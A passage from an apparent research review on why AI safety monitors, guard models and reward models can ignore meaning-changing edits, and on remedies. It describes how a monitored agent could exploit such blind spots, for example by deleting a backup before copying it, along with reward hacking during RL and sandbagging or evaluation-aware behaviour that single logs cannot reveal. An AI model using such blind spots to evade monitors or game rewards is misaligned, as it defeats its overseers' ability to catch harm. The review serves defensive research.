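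Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. Of the 100 ℓ0 edits, 55 succeeded, typically by changing about 25 of the picture's 784 pixels. (The paper also reports that 34 kept their old label and 18 had no consensus, but the three counts add up to 107, so at least one is slightly off.) The automated ℓ∞ edits succeeded 21% of the time at a limit of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4, while edits made by hand at 0.4 succeeded 88% of the time.

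The table's middle column shows each model's accuracy under ordinary attacks, which change up to 25 pixels to make the model misread a digit. The last column shows how often the model agrees with people on the successful ℓ0 edits, which changed the digit itself.

| Model | Right under ordinary attacks | Agrees with people when the digit changed |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% |
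| Trained against ℓ∞ changes | 0% | 56% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% |
| ℓ0-Sparse | 45% | 38% |
| Trained against ℓ2 changes | 40% | 27% |

Every defended model agreed with people less often than the undefended one did. Greater robustness did not always mean lower agreement, since Binary-ABS resisted ordinary attacks best but had only the third-lowest agreement (last column). These models differ in design as well as in robustness, so a comparison within one design is more informative. When the researchers trained the same network against larger and larger changes, its agreement with people on the altered digits fell.

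The training also did harm at larger changes than it protected against. A network trained against changes of up to 0.3 was right on 92% of ordinary attacks of that size but only 7% of attacks at 0.4, so its protection ended almost exactly at the limit used in training. Yet a network trained only up to 0.2 was already worse than an undefended one on altered digits at 0.3 and above, so a cautious choice of ε doesn't guarantee safety.

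One model's developers had proved that, on at least 87% of test pictures, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct verdict. The proof was sound, but when a change within that limit turned the picture into a different digit, the guaranteed verdict was wrong. On the 100 automated examples at that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade examples. A model that never responded to a changed digit would score about the same, because people kept the original label on about 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones.

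Rauter, Nocker and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own network in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). Robust training raised the network's accuracy under ordinary attacks from 0% to 88.9% but lowered its accuracy on 100 digits altered by hand from 80.0% to 57.9%. Accuracy on normal digits fell only from 99.9% to 96.2%. They also concluded that people have to label the automatically generated examples, because the program that generates them doesn't label them reliably.

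The problem also occurs outside image models. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) uses a reference classifier to mark where the correct label of a node in a graph changes. In artificial test data, every graph neural network it assessed kept the same prediction beyond that boundary for many nodes. The paper calls this "over-robustness".

Tramèr and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Engstrom and colleagues, who found that robust training made it *harder* to find two images with different correct labels and nearly the same output scores. Robust training may therefore preserve more meaning in a model's scores, even as it makes the final verdict less responsive to small edits. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would help an activation probe.

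### Why ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the fault

A model that ignores meaningful changes can still do well on a normal test, as the classifier of concentric spheres did. Tramèr and colleagues use a small artificial problem to show how a robustness test can even favour such a model. Each input belongs to a class z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and has two important features:

- x₁ = z/2. The oracle's label is the sign of x₁, so this feature alone decides the right answer.
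- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.

In the world at large k is big, which makes x₂ almost useless. If k = 100, x₂ matches the class only 50.5% of the time. Datasets, however, are tidier than the world. The MNIST digits, for example, are all centred and straightened. The paper represents this tidying by lowering k to 1 + α, where α is small. If α = 0.02, x₂ matches the class 99% of the time. (The full version also has label noise and many weak features, which explain oversensitivity.)

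We can compare two classifiers on the tidy data, one that uses only x₁ and one that uses only x₂. An attacker may change each feature by up to 0.99, and the standard robustness test counts any verdict that differs from the original label as an error.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on the standard robustness test |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₁ (the right rule) | 100% | 0% |
| Sign of x₂ | 99% | 99% |

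Since x₁ is always 0.5 or −0.5, a permitted change of 0.6 can reverse its sign. No permitted change can reverse the sign of x₂, which is 1 or −1. The standard test therefore gives a nearly perfect score to the classifier that wrongly relies on x₂, and zero to the one that correctly relies on x₁. But moving x₁ from 0.5 to −0.1 also changes the oracle's label, so the x₁ classifier is right to change its verdict. The x₂ classifier keeps its old verdict after every such change. Ordinary accuracy hardly separates the two, because x₁ and x₂ nearly always have the same sign in the clean data.

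Tramèr and colleagues call x₂ an overly robust feature. They suggest the number of bright pixels as a real example in MNIST. It is fairly good at identifying an 8 in that dataset and hard to alter with small changes, but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. For a monitor, the topic of a request could be such a feature. Rewording a request doesn't change its topic, and in a carelessly collected training set the topic may predict the label very well.

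A model can fit its training data while ignoring all changes up to size ε only if no two examples within that distance have different labels. A single pair of instructions that differ only in "before" versus "after" but need different labels would violate this condition, since a monitor that ignores every one-word edit must mislabel one of them. Ordinary training data for monitors probably contains few such pairs.

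### Synonyms and antonyms

Language models show a similar but smaller trade-off. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa with SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms so that the model learns to give the same answer despite the change. They tested the models on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and on QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates.

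A synonym attack succeeds if replacing words with synonyms changes the model's verdict, and an antonym attack succeeds if swapping in one antonym doesn't. Each cell shows the percentage after ordinary training, then after SAFER:

| Model and task | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 36.6 → 10.6 | 57.5 → 63.3 | 84.0 → 83.8 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 30.9 → 10.0 | 55.9 → 67.2 | 87.7 → 86.2 |
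| BERT, QQP | 21.2 → 4.8 | 44.9 → 50.1 | 90.8 → 90.9 |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 18.9 → 4.9 | 40.5 → 46.1 | 91.2 → 91.3 |

SAFER made the models much less oversensitive and somewhat more invariant in all four cases. A developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have noticed almost no change, especially on QQP. With smaller training batches, synonym attacks succeeded even less often and antonym attacks more often, which fits the idea that reducing oversensitivity increases invariance.

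Some of the rise in the antonym column may be harmless, however, because swapping in an antonym doesn't always change the correct verdict. Chen and colleagues give the example of "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", which still implies a wish for outdoor activities if "great" becomes "bad". A model that keeps its verdict there is correct, but the measure counts it as fooled. Training that makes a model steadier in general would raise that count too. The researchers chose tasks where antonyms usually change the correct label, but they don't report how often it changed.

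The trade-off didn't appear in every test. When the edit added or removed a "not", Chen and colleagues found a trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI. They also tested another robust training method, A2T, which lowered the success rate of synonym attacks by 6 to 15 percentage points. The success rate of antonym attacks changed by no more than two points in three of the four cases and fell from 44.9% to 36.3% in the fourth (BERT on QQP). A2T protected against synonym attacks less well than SAFER did, so its milder side effects may reflect milder training. Still, the A2T results show that a model can become less oversensitive without becoming more invariant.

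Chen and colleagues attribute the trade-off they found with SAFER to misalignment. SAFER treats a word's nearest neighbours among GloVe embeddings as its synonyms. These embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, as "before" and "after" do. A word's neighbours can therefore include its opposite, and training on them would teach a model to ignore the difference that matters in the backup example.

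Neither task is much like monitoring. The researchers tried a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, but they dropped it because adding toxic words fooled the available models almost every time, which left little room for training to make the problem worse.

### Training reward models on paraphrases

Newer methods replace word swaps with paraphrases written by a language model. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, used them to make reward models steadier. They started from a Llama 3 model and a dataset of scored answers, and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase every answer y as ỹ. The loss for a question x and human score s is:

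(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term rewards accurate scores. The second penalizes the model for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. α, which is set to 10, controls the strength of this penalty.

They evaluated the model on pairs of answers from RewardBench and on versions of those pairs altered by paraphrasing, typing errors and other edits that should not affect which answer is better. These are the accuracies after ordinary training, then after training with the paraphrase penalty:

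| RewardBench category | Original pairs | Altered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 |

In every category, the model became steadier but less accurate on the original pairs. The loss of accuracy could mean that the penalty blurred real differences between good and bad answers, or that the model stopped using accidental clues in the benchmark. Wu and colleagues found such clues in RewardBench, including a different answer format for right and wrong solutions in mathematics. A model that stops using them will lose accuracy on the original pairs even if it is no worse at telling good answers from bad. This second explanation fits the three categories where accuracy on the altered pairs rose, but not Safety, where accuracy fell on both versions. Wu and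 colleagues suggest that Safety accuracy fell because the training set had no explicit safety examples.

They didn't test edits that change which answer is better, and they describe their work as complementary to research on such edits. One of their tests might even reward excessive invariance, because they delete a random word from the question and from each answer and expect the ranking to stay the same. The deleted word will sometimes be "not". They required the edited text to have a sentence embedding similar to the original's, but embeddings often register negation poorly.

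The best evidence against serious harm comes from using the reward model to select answers. When the steadier reward model chose the best of 64 answers, an LLM judge preferred its choices to the ordinary model's, with win rates of up to 59% across the uses tested. A reward model that had stopped responding to content would have chosen worse answers. However, the judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which also wrote the paraphrases, and overall preference doesn't test whether the reward model still responds to single decisive details.

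### Training guard models on paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained six guard models in a similar way: two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. For each answer from a language model, they collected paraphrases, calculated one target score for the whole set, and trained the guard to give every member that score:

loss = average over paraphrases of |pᵢ − p̂|

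Here pᵢ is the guard's estimate of the probability that paraphrase i is safe, and p̂ is the target. Unlike the loss for reward models, this loss has no term for human labels, so a guard that gave every input the same score would have a loss of zero.

Something close to this happened when Pinneri and Louizos used the average score of each set as the training target. The guards changed their verdicts least often in this version, but mostly because training had pushed their scores towards "safe". Some guards no longer gave any answer a confidently unsafe score. Pinneri and Louizos call this robust "in a trivial sense". Accuracy on BeaverTails, a dataset of answers with human safety labels, fell slightly.

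Pinneri and Louizos's final method picks a more cautious target when a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest. It cut the average rate at which paraphrases changed the verdict from 44.5% to 24.7% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 27.9% to 9.1% for Granite Guardian 8B. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by one to three percentage points for five of the six guards and stayed about the same for the other. This is good evidence that the guards didn't simply start approving everything, but weak evidence about small edits, because Pinneri and Louizos, like Wu and colleagues, tested no edits that change the meaning.

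The quality of the paraphrases is also a concern. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small and fairly old model, both wrote and checked them. On a standard set of sentence pairs rated by people, only 64% of the pairs it accepted at the paper's "operational" setting had nearly the same meaning. Requiring more than 98% confidence raised this to 92%, but the checker then accepted only 6.5% of the true matches. Only about a quarter of all pairs in that test matched. Paraphrases written for training are more likely to be correct, so the share of bad ones in training was probably well below 36%.

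Some paraphrases that changed the meaning did get through. One of the paper's examples of improved stability pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access". The first bars everyone, while the second bars only people without permission. Llama Guard 3 8B gave them safety scores of 0.21 and 0.90 before training, and 0.12 and 0.44 afterwards. The paper counts the smaller gap as a success, but a guard for an AI agent has to distinguish forbidden access from permitted access.

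### When the paraphrases are accurate

In principle, the trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues describe comes from a bad measure of similarity and will disappear with a good one. A perfect classifier gives accurate paraphrases the same verdict, so training for this would not penalize it. In the digit experiments, training would have penalized a perfect classifier because some of the changes within ε produced a different digit. The two goals conflict only when the training set includes edits that change the right verdict.

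The most direct test of this reply is in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which studied OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In simulation, OpenVLA completed 85.6% of one set of tasks when the instructions used the exact wording from its training, but only 47.6% when they were paraphrased. After further training on 210 paraphrased instructions, it succeeded on 83.6% of the paraphrased versions. A control model given the same amount of extra training without paraphrases reached 50.8%.

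Li and colleagues then checked whether the model had become steady because it was ignoring its instructions. They gave it the instruction for a different task and measured how often it still completed the original one. A model that ignored instructions would have kept completing the original task. The success rate was 2.4% before the paraphrase training and 2.8% after it, so the model was still following its instructions. In another set of tasks, where only the instruction shows what to do, the success rate stayed at 0%.

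This result is encouraging, partly because the paraphrases were flawed. One of the researchers judged that 78 of the 240 evaluation paraphrases changed the task, although an LLM judge had approved them all. The training also kept the correct movements as labels, so the model couldn't reduce its loss by doing the same thing every time. But the model only had to tell ten tasks apart, and the wrong instruction described a different task altogether. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if one decisive word changed in an otherwise familiar instruction.

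In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) filtered paraphrases much more carefully than Pinneri and Louizos did. They discarded a paraphrase if any of three models (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) detected a difference in meaning, even one as small as an added "slowly". In a sample of 210, this removed 24 of the 25 paraphrases that people had flagged, but also 17 that people considered fine.

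The benchmark also shows that a model can be both steady and accurate. Models score a robot's progress from 1 to 5, with the goal worded in several ways. RoboReward-4B, a model trained specifically to score robots, gave contradictory verdicts on only 3.4% of recordings when the paraphrases swapped individual words, and its scores were off by an average of 0.32. Steadiness didn't guarantee accuracy, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave contradictory verdicts on only 5.1% of recordings but was off by 1.0 on average, while the less steady Gemini 3 Flash was off by 0.68.

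Lemma 4 still applies when paraphrases are filtered carefully, because a paraphrase is accurate only if it couldn't change the verdict, and that depends on the monitor's policy. "Anyone" and "unauthorized" may be close enough for a monitor that detects hate speech, but not for one that guards access to a server. A general-purpose check on meaning will miss some of these differences unless the developer gives it the policy, and even then its accuracy is limited by how well it interprets the policy.

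Training on paraphrases, even perfectly accurate ones, corrects only a monitor's reliance on wording. An accurate paraphrase preserves both the topic of an instruction and the order of copying and deleting, so this training doesn't penalize a monitor for judging by topic alone. If a monitor approved both backup instructions because they were about routine maintenance, more training on paraphrases would not correct it.

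## How could excessive invariance be exploited against oversight?

Excessive invariance is most dangerous when something favours harmful inputs or actions that a monitor fails to tell apart from harmless ones. A person can choose to send such inputs, a monitored model can choose such actions, and training can push a model towards whatever its reward model fails to penalize, even if nobody intends it. Researchers have demonstrated the training effect in small experiments. For people and monitored models, the evidence mostly shows that exploitation is possible, not that it has happened.

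### Why averages mislead

Suppose a monitor catches every harmful instruction except those that put steps in the wrong order, such as deleting a backup before copying it. If these make up 1% of the harmful instructions it normally receives, its recall (the share of harmful inputs it catches) is 99%. Its recall drops to zero if someone sends only wrong-order instructions.

Overall recall is a weighted average:

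recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here wₖ is the share of harmful inputs that belong to kind k, and rₖ is the monitor's recall on that kind. In a test set drawn from ordinary traffic, the weights reflect how often each kind occurs in that traffic. Someone who chooses the inputs can put all the weight on the kind with the lowest recall by sending only that kind.

An ordinary test may not reveal the problem. In a random sample of 200 harmful instructions, the auditor would expect two wrong-order ones and has a 13% chance of getting none. Someone probing the monitor needs only one success, which they can then repeat.

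Karne measured a gap of this kind with no attacker involved. Language models rewrote 647 harmful requests to make them more or less explicit while keeping the intent. Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 when the wording was blunt and 340 when it was indirect. Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. Qwen3Guard caught 55% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused but only 26% of those Gemma answered. Llama Guard 3 caught 26% and 4% respectively. The figures for answered requests matter more, because a guard adds nothing by catching a request that the model would have refused anyway. Qwen3Guard missed most of the answered requests even though its AUROC on the indirect requests was a respectable 0.85.

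The softer wording didn't change the right verdict, so this failure is oversensitivity, but the same arithmetic applies to an invariance failure. The result also suggests that a person could find a monitor's weakness without studying the monitor, because anyone who tries different wordings until the model answers will tend to arrive at requests that the monitor also misses.

### A model that chooses its own behaviour

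A monitored model could exploit excessive invariance if it had a reason to cause harm, some idea of which details the monitor ignores, and a way to cause the harm through one of them. An agent that wanted to destroy the customer records could issue the usual two commands in the wrong order. It wouldn't need strange text or a disguised command, and the log would look almost the same as the log of a routine migration.

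Earlier tests show that some monitors would allow this kind of exploitation. Qwen3Guard, for example, approved 72 of 80 forbidden operations that differed from allowed ones only in the permission. But the researchers wrote those cases, and no agent discovered that the guard ignored permissions and then exploited it.

Some kinds of misbehaviour are hard to detect from any single log. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives the examples of a model that behaves differently when it detects an evaluation and one that deliberately underperforms. Each consists of a difference between two runs, and a monitor that reads one run may receive nothing that reveals it. Xu derives a limit on the balanced accuracy of any such monitor:

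balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

TV is the total variation distance between the logs of good and bad runs. It is 0 when both kinds of run produce the same logs equally often, and 1 when no log could come from both. If TV is 0.5, no monitor can exceed 75% accuracy.

Xu tested nine language models on a simpler problem, in which an assistant states a personal detail that may belong to another customer. When the leaked detail looked just like the customer's own, all nine models performed at chance, because no better score was possible. When it was obviously the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, a 20-line program scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9%. A perfect score was possible in that case, so the whole shortfall came from the models. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer ones may do better. Xu's program generated the leaks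 at random, so the result measures how much a model could hide, not whether it would try.

### Training that drifts into the blind spot

Reinforcement learning can find a reward model's faults without anyone intending it to. If a bad answer gets a high score, training makes similar answers more common. Tiwari and colleagues, whose tests on edited solutions appeared earlier, also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. The only reward was a process reward model's score.

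With Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B as the reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. (The paper's abstract puts the rewards above 0.9, but the detailed results give only "above 0.8" for Skywork.)

By the end of the Qwen run, the model gave the same answer to every problem, a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The reward model is designed to detect the first wrong step, and that sentence contains none, so the score stayed at its maximum even with the whole solution removed. Arguably, the reward model worked correctly and the mistake was using it as the only measure of success, much as a medical rubric with no criterion for dose would not penalize an overdose.

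The Skywork run produced elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out what the reward model was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it, and 0.472 once the solutions had been rephrased. Style therefore accounts for this share of the gain:

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

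That 43% is oversensitivity, because the reward dropped when only the wording changed. The other 57% of the gain remained after rephrasing. Accuracy on the training problems was close to zero, so most of that 57% was presumably reward for wrong reasoning, which makes it the better candidate for excessive invariance. The same kind of rephrasing had lowered the larger Skywork model's scores on ordinary solutions by only about 0.02, so a test on ordinary solutions can badly underestimate a weakness that a model will later learn to exploit during training.

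The experiment has clear limits. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3% to 4% means about one correct answer. The problems were also far too hard for the model, and Tiwari and colleagues report no comparison run that rewarded correct answers, so a perfect reward model might not have taught it much either. The experiment does show that the reward can rise almost to its maximum while nearly all the answers stay wrong.

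A direct search for strings of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions increased the small Skywork model's score from 0.24 to 0.95 but lowered the Qwen model's. Ordinary training against the Qwen model still went wrong within 100 steps, so a developer who had tested it only with the deliberate search would have been falsely reassured.

Choosing the best of several finished answers applies the same pressure more mildly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) considers a developer who generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scoring errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, not counting any error shared by all K answers. Going from 8 answers to 64 raises this limit by about 41%.

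### Feedback from a judge that lacks the task

A judge can also do damage when another model acts on its reports. Kumar and colleagues tested this with 1,080 responses to instructions with checkable constraints, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each response and reported faults, the model that wrote the response revised it, and a program counted how many of the 1,664 constraints the revisions satisfied.

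In one version, the judge received only the response, without the instruction, so its report could not depend on the constraints and was excessively invariant by construction. The share of satisfied constraints fell from 84% to 70%. When the writer was told to revise without a report, the share rose to 87%.

The difference came mostly from constraints the writers broke while revising. After reading the uninformed judge's reports, they fixed 90 constraints and broke 331. When simply asked to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. Of the 331 broken constraints, the judge had wrongly reported 185 as violated, and the other 146 were side effects of edits aimed at something else. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints satisfied fell with each round of feedback, from 85% at the start to 73%, 71% and 68%.

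Kumar and colleagues ran the same loop on factual questions (HaluEval QA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table gives the percentage of constraints satisfied or answers correct:

| Feedback | Instructions | Factual questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Judge without the needed material | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| Judge with the needed material | 88 | 78 | 86 |
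| Bare request to revise | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| Correct report from a checker | 90 | 81 | 91 |

The result for instructions only partly generalizes. On factual questions, the uninformed judge did about as much harm as the bare request. In mathematics, the bare request did much more harm, perhaps because a model told to revise a correct solution changes it even though it has nothing to check it against.

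Withholding the whole instruction is also harsher than most real designs. A more realistic version gave the judge the user's request but not the constraints, as if those were in a separate system prompt. The share of constraints satisfied still fell by 8 percentage points. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the judge, it also made results worse on all three tasks without the needed material and better on all three with it.

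### How stability checks can confirm a wrong verdict

A common defence against manipulation is to reword an input several times and trust the monitor's verdict only if it stays the same. This can expose a monitor that relies on particular words, but not one that ignores a detail that matters, because accurate paraphrases all keep that detail. For example, a monitor that ignores the order of steps will approve "delete the backup before copying it" in ten different wordings, and the wrong verdict will pass the check.

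The paraphrase check also rarely flags an answer when a guard is confident. Pinneri and Louizos found that, for each of six untrained guards, at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict on less than 1% of the answers the guard had confidently rated safe. Most of those answers probably were safe, so the figure doesn't show how many mistakes the check would miss. But for paraphrasing to expose confident wrong approvals, it would have to reverse them much more often than the other approvals.

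A mathematical certificate of stability has the same weakness. Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit classifier that provably kept its original label for a picture that had been changed into a different digit.

A guard whose verdicts stay the same when the user's request is translated may be ignoring the request. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested whether 19 guards changed their verdicts on an agent's actions when users' requests were translated into five languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash's error rates didn't shift in any language. Its verdicts were also identical in all 3,660 comparisons when the request was removed, so it was stable because it didn't use the request.

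That may have been harmless on this benchmark, where the attacks are in the material the agent reads and a guard can often recognize them without the user's request. The experiment doesn't show whether Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest guard in the study, would use the request when the verdict depended on it, for example when the user had authorized a review of an invoice but not a payment. A test that scores guards only on stability can't measure this.

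Repeating the same question is no better as a check. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with about 52% across all the questions, so strong agreement was hardly any evidence of correctness. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and these were exam questions rather than monitoring decisions, but the method's weakness doesn't depend on either.

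### When a second monitor helps

A second monitor helps if it catches harmful inputs that the first one misses. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful inputs. If their errors are independent, only 1% get past both, but if they have the same blind spot, the full 10% do and the second monitor adds no protection. Even when the errors are independent, a person who chooses the inputs can raise the miss rate above 1% by sending only the kind that both monitors miss.

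Language models tend to share errors even when different companies build them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

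n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise n above 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The right answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

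Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error that they all make. Afrin and Shihab split each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and a part u that is its own. With J judges:

- the variance of the average score's error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J;
- the expected disagreement is Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Adding judges shrinks the individual part of the error but not the shared part, c, which doesn't appear in the formula for disagreement. Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If every judge gives an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and every judge overrated it by 3. Finding out which is true requires outside evidence about the answer's quality. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about checks that look for contradictions, since a self-consistent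 shared error produces none.

Xu discovered by accident that two frontier language models had missed the same flaw. Both had approved all 40 parts of an early version of the benchmark on leaked personal details. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could have guessed the answer from that pattern. Correcting the flaw overturned three of the study's findings.

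Extra monitors also produce extra false alarms, so a fair comparison holds the false-alarm rate fixed. Karne did this with 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were blunt but answered when the wording was softer. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, missed 153 of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At the same rate, no pair of monitors did better when a request was flagged if either monitor flagged it. When the two monitors' scores were averaged instead, one of the 21 pairs did better, missing 133. Combining all seven monitors missed 184, more than the best one alone.

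Different information seems to help more than a different model. In Xu's tests, language models scored 50.4%, which is chance, when they had to imagine a second run for comparison, and 90.0% when they received a real second run and a rule for comparing it with the first. In the backup example, a small program that checks whether a finished copy exists would be useless against most threats, but it would catch the one mistake that a language model that ignores order would miss.

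### Deployed systems and the cost of blocking too much

Public evidence that anyone has exploited excessive invariance in a deployed monitor is hard to find, but this is only weak reassurance because a successful attack would appear in the log as an ordinary approval. Most of the documented failures in deployed filters are false positives. Perspective kept scoring insults as toxic after someone negated them, and commercial moderation services flagged people who quoted hate speech to condemn it. Researchers found these failures, but their studies don't measure how the errors affected the people whose comments were wrongly flagged.

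Wrongly blocking harmless inputs can affect far more people than missing attacks does, because harmful inputs are usually rare. If 100 of 100,000 instructions are harmful, a monitor that catches all of them but also blocks 5% of the harmless ones will block 4,995 harmless instructions. An employee who is still blocked after correcting an instruction may look for a way around the monitor.

In an extreme case from *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B with one prompt flagged all the harmful requests in the XSTest test set, but also 97% of the harmless ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. It gave nearly every request the same verdict. Swapping the order of the answer options cut the false alarms to 33%, so much of the problem came from the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B flagged 16% to 24% of the harmless requests across the three prompts tested. Both are small, older models.

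Closing a blind spot can increase false alarms. When Xu's monitors compared only the requested detail across two runs, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. Comparing the whole response caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but it also flagged 75.7% of clean responses, because harmless wording varies from run to run.

An attacker could also exploit overblocking. If one alarming phrase triggers a monitor regardless of later context, an attacker could put such a phrase in a shared document to stop an agent from doing legitimate work on it. The probes that flagged conversations about a disease-themed game suggest this is possible, though those tests involved no attacker.

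## What reduces excessive invariance, and at what cost?

Training on matched pairs or letting a model reason before it answers can greatly reduce excessive invariance. Matched pairs have worked best on the kinds of edit that appeared in training, and reasoning can make a monitor many times slower. Explicit rules are fast and exact but cover only the cases someone wrote down. Few studies measured a remedy's effect on both excessive invariance and oversensitivity, so it is often unknown how much oversensitivity a remedy adds.

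### Training on synonyms and antonyms together

Chen, Ji and Evans had found that training on synonym swaps alone made language models more likely to ignore antonyms. Their remedy, *Balanced Adversarial Training*, uses both. For each training sentence x, a program makes one version x_s with synonyms swapped in and another, x_a, with an antonym swapped in. The training loss gets an extra term:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a))

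Here d is the distance between two sentences in the model's internal representation, and λ sets the weight of the new term. The term is zero only if the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least the margin m. In the backup example, the term would push "before copying it" away from "after copying it" and pull "once you have copied it" closer to it.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on the same two tasks as before, sentence implication (MNLI) and duplicate questions (QQP). The columns show, in order, the percentage of attacks that succeed after ordinary training, balanced training, and SAFER, which trains on synonyms only.

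| Model and task | Antonym attack | Synonym attack | Synonym attack after SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 57.5 → 34.3 | 36.6 → 25.7 | 10.6 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 55.9 → 33.0 | 30.9 → 27.5 | 10.0 |
| BERT, QQP | 44.9 → 16.2 | 21.2 → 15.7 | 4.8 |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 40.5 → 13.0 | 18.9 → 16.9 | 4.9 |

Both errors were rarer than after ordinary training, and accuracy on ordinary inputs changed by less than one point. However, synonym attacks succeeded two to four times as often as with SAFER.

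It is less clear what the models learned, because the training and test antonyms came from the same dictionary, and a model that changed its answer whenever a word was replaced with an antonym would do well on this test. Chen and colleagues do not report testing the balanced method on inputs where "not" was added or removed, numbers were changed or events were reordered.

### Training on altered digits

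Rauter and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, training on invariance examples. A program altered 500 handwritten digits to resemble other digits, and ten people labelled the results. The test used 100 digits that people had altered by hand. The table gives the percentage classified correctly.

| Training | Normal digits | Ordinary attacks | Digits altered by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
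| Against ordinary attacks | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| Against ordinary attacks, then on altered digits | 99.0 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| Both at once | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

Training on both at once is a reasonable compromise. It scores 13 points higher on altered digits than training only against ordinary attacks, and 10 points lower on ordinary attacks. But no version matched the 80% scored by the network with no special training, and giving that network extra training on altered digits lowered its score slightly, to 77.9%. Perhaps 500 examples were too few, or perhaps what the network learned from the program's alterations didn't carry over to alterations made by hand. The second explanation would be discouraging for monitors, where the range of possible edits is much wider.

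Wrong labels did far more damage. When the researchers labeled each altered picture with its original digit, the ordinary network's accuracy on normal digits fell to 7.9%. A developer who generates thousands of edits intended to change the meaning of a monitor's examples therefore needs to know which ones did.

### Better answers, worse answers and ties

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reward models in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of pair to ordinary preference data.

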